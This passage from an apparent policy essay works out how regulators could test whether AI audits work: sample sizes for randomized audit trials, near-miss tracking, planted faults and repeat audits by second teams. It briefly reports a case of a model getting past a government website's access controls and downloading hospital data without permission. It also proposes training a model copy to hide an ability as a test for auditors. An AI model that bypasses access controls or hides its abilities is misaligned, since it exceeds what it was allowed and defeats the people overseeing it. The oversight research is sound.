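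Shared software is a harder problem, because when a vendor corrects its model after one insurer's audit, the fix also reaches insurers in the comparison group that use the model. Randomizing by vendor would avoid this, but there are probably too few vendors. The trial would therefore mostly measure the effect of audits on faults in how each deployer uses its software.

### How many incidents the trial needs

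Let *N* be the expected number of incidents in the comparison group, and *r* the incident rate in the drawn group divided by the rate in the comparison group. For a 9 percent fall, *r* is 0.91. If incidents are independent, the logarithm of the ratio between the two counts has a variance of about 1/N + 1/(rN). The trial needs a large enough *N* for the expected fall to stand out from this random variation, which gives

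N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1/r) / (ln r)².

The 1.96 comes from the usual two-sided test at the 5 percent level. The 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent power, or an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With *r* = 0.91,

N = 7.84 × 2.099 / 0.00889 ≈ 1,850.

The drawn group would have about 1,680 incidents. If 5 percent of decisions are wrong, reviewers would have to judge 37,000 decisions in each group. At 20 minutes per decision, reviewing both groups would take about 14 people a year.

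The formula assumes that the two groups are the same size, that observers follow both for the same time and find the same share of incidents in each, and that incidents are independent. It also uses the effect of being assigned to an audit, so if the draw raises a deployer's chance of an audit by only 50 percentage points, a 9 percent effect per audit becomes a 4.5 percent assignment effect.

The least realistic assumption is that incidents are independent. A deployer with faulty software will get many decisions wrong, so its incidents come in clusters. If the number of incidents per deployer has a variance three times its mean, the trial needs three times as many incidents, or about 5,550. Adding deployers would help more than reviewing more decisions at the same ones, because the extra decisions would mostly reconfirm which deployers have faulty software.

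The table assumes this threefold clustering. It also assumes that reviewers judge 37 decisions at each deployer and find an average of 1.85 wrong decisions per deployer in the comparison group.

| Fall caused by being drawn | Incidents needed in the comparison group if independent | Deployers needed in each group with clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 | 80 |
| 20% | 350 | 570 |
| 9% | 1,850 | 3,000 |
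| 4.5% | 7,600 | 12,300 |

A regulator that audits 200 deployers a year would need 15 years to audit the 3,000 required to detect a 9 percent fall. It would need about three years to audit enough deployers to detect a 20 percent fall, and five months for a 50 percent fall. Effects that large are possible because correcting software can remove a fault completely, but nobody knows how common they are.

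The federal lottery of safety inspections shows that clustering matters. Workplaces not drawn in the lottery averaged 4.62 serious injuries a year, so even one year of data from the 85 percent with records would include about 36,000 injuries. By the simple formula, about 13,000 would be enough to detect the 3.4 percent fall that the researchers estimated, yet their confidence interval barely excluded zero.

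A small regulator could pool its trial with those of other states or countries that use the same definitions and the same method of random selection. It could also record each deployer's error rate before the selection and adjust for it, which removes some of the variation between deployers.

### Too few developers and too few catastrophes

A randomized trial would not work for the dozen or so companies that build the most capable models. Suppose a regulator audited six of them and each of the other six had 20 serious incidents a year. Even if incidents were independent, the trial would need 1,850 of them in the comparison group, which would take about 15 years. By then the companies and their models would be very different. One careless developer could also skew the result, and half of the developers would go unaudited throughout the trial.

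Catastrophes are even harder to study. Suppose the industry has a 1 percent chance of causing one each year and audits would halve that chance. By the formula, a trial would need about 50 catastrophes in the comparison group, which would take about 5,000 years at one per century.

Twenty years without a catastrophe would also give a regulator almost no evidence that its audits helped, because the chance of avoiding one for that long is 82 percent without audits and 90 percent with them.

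### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. In one of OpenAI's cases, a model got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data without permission. Near misses are much more common than catastrophes, and they can show which safeguards are failing.

To track near misses over time, a regulator needs to know how much companies use their agents. If near misses double while agents do four times as much work, the rate has halved. The regulator also needs a detection method that stays the same. OpenAI's automated grader marked some of the model's responses in the hospital case as correct and others as incorrect, so a count based on that grader would have depended partly on its mistakes. Outsiders who search a fixed number of randomly chosen logs each month would produce a more reliable series.

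A drop in one type of near miss may be weak evidence of a drop in others. A company might stop its agents from entering websites without permission and still have a model that helps people make biological weapons. Near misses are therefore most useful for judging safeguards against similar accidents.

### Planted faults and second teams

Regulators can also test whether auditors would notice a serious problem. A small group at the regulator and the company could plant faults, much as airports test their staff with fake weapons. The group might delete two days from a copy of a log, attach invented evidence to a safety claim, or train a copy of a model to hide an ability. The faults should be in copies so that the test doesn't put users at risk.

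If the auditors find 14 of 20 planted faults, their detection rate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 46 to 88 percent. The regulator could also have two teams look for the same faults, one with full access to the company's systems and one without, to see how much the extra access helps. The results depend on how closely the planted faults resemble real ones, since auditors may easily find a deleted log and still miss a real problem that nobody thought to imitate.

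A second team that repeats an audit without seeing the first team's results can find real faults that the first team missed. Suppose one team finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The first team found six of the second team's 10 faults, so it probably finds about 60 percent of all faults. That implies a total of about 20 faults (12 / 0.6). Together the teams found 16, so about four remain undiscovered.

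This estimate is too low if some faults are hard for everyone to find, because both teams will miss the same ones. Using teams with different methods reduces this error. Repeat checks are also a good way to catch dishonest auditors, as in Gujarat.

Planted faults and second teams measure how well auditors find problems, but not whether the company fixes those problems or whether anyone is safer as a result. A regulator should therefore also record how many serious findings the company has corrected after six months.

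### Starting audits at different times

If a regulator plans to audit everyone eventually, it can still test whether audits prevent harm by choosing at random who goes first. Suppose it oversees 3,000 deployers and can audit 1,000 a year. In the first year it can compare harm among the 1,000 it has audited with harm among the 2,000 still waiting. By the end of the third year no unaudited group is left, so the method can't measure long-term effects.

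Some older OSHA studies did something similar by comparing workplaces inspected early in the year with those inspected late in the same year. According to CLEAR, one of them found that early inspections reduced the annual injury rate by 16 percent in 1973, but the effect in 1974 was smaller and statistically insignificant. CLEAR considers this comparison reliable only for the years before 1978. After the ruling in the Barlow's case, OSHA began inspecting earlier in the year the workplaces that were most likely to be unsafe, so the early and late groups were no longer alike.

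To find out whether audits prevent harm, an AI regulator would have to audit deployers in random order and keep that order secret. A deployer that knows its audit is two years away might put off fixing problems, which would make the audits look more effective than they are.

Delaying whole audits of the largest developers would be too dangerous, and there are too few of these companies for a strong comparison. A regulator could instead audit them all from the start and add one extra check, such as random searches of agents' logs, to teams in random order. If a developer has 40 teams, the regulator could start with 20 and compare how often each half skips a required safety test. Because the teams share managers and talk to one another, the comparison would probably understate the check's benefit.
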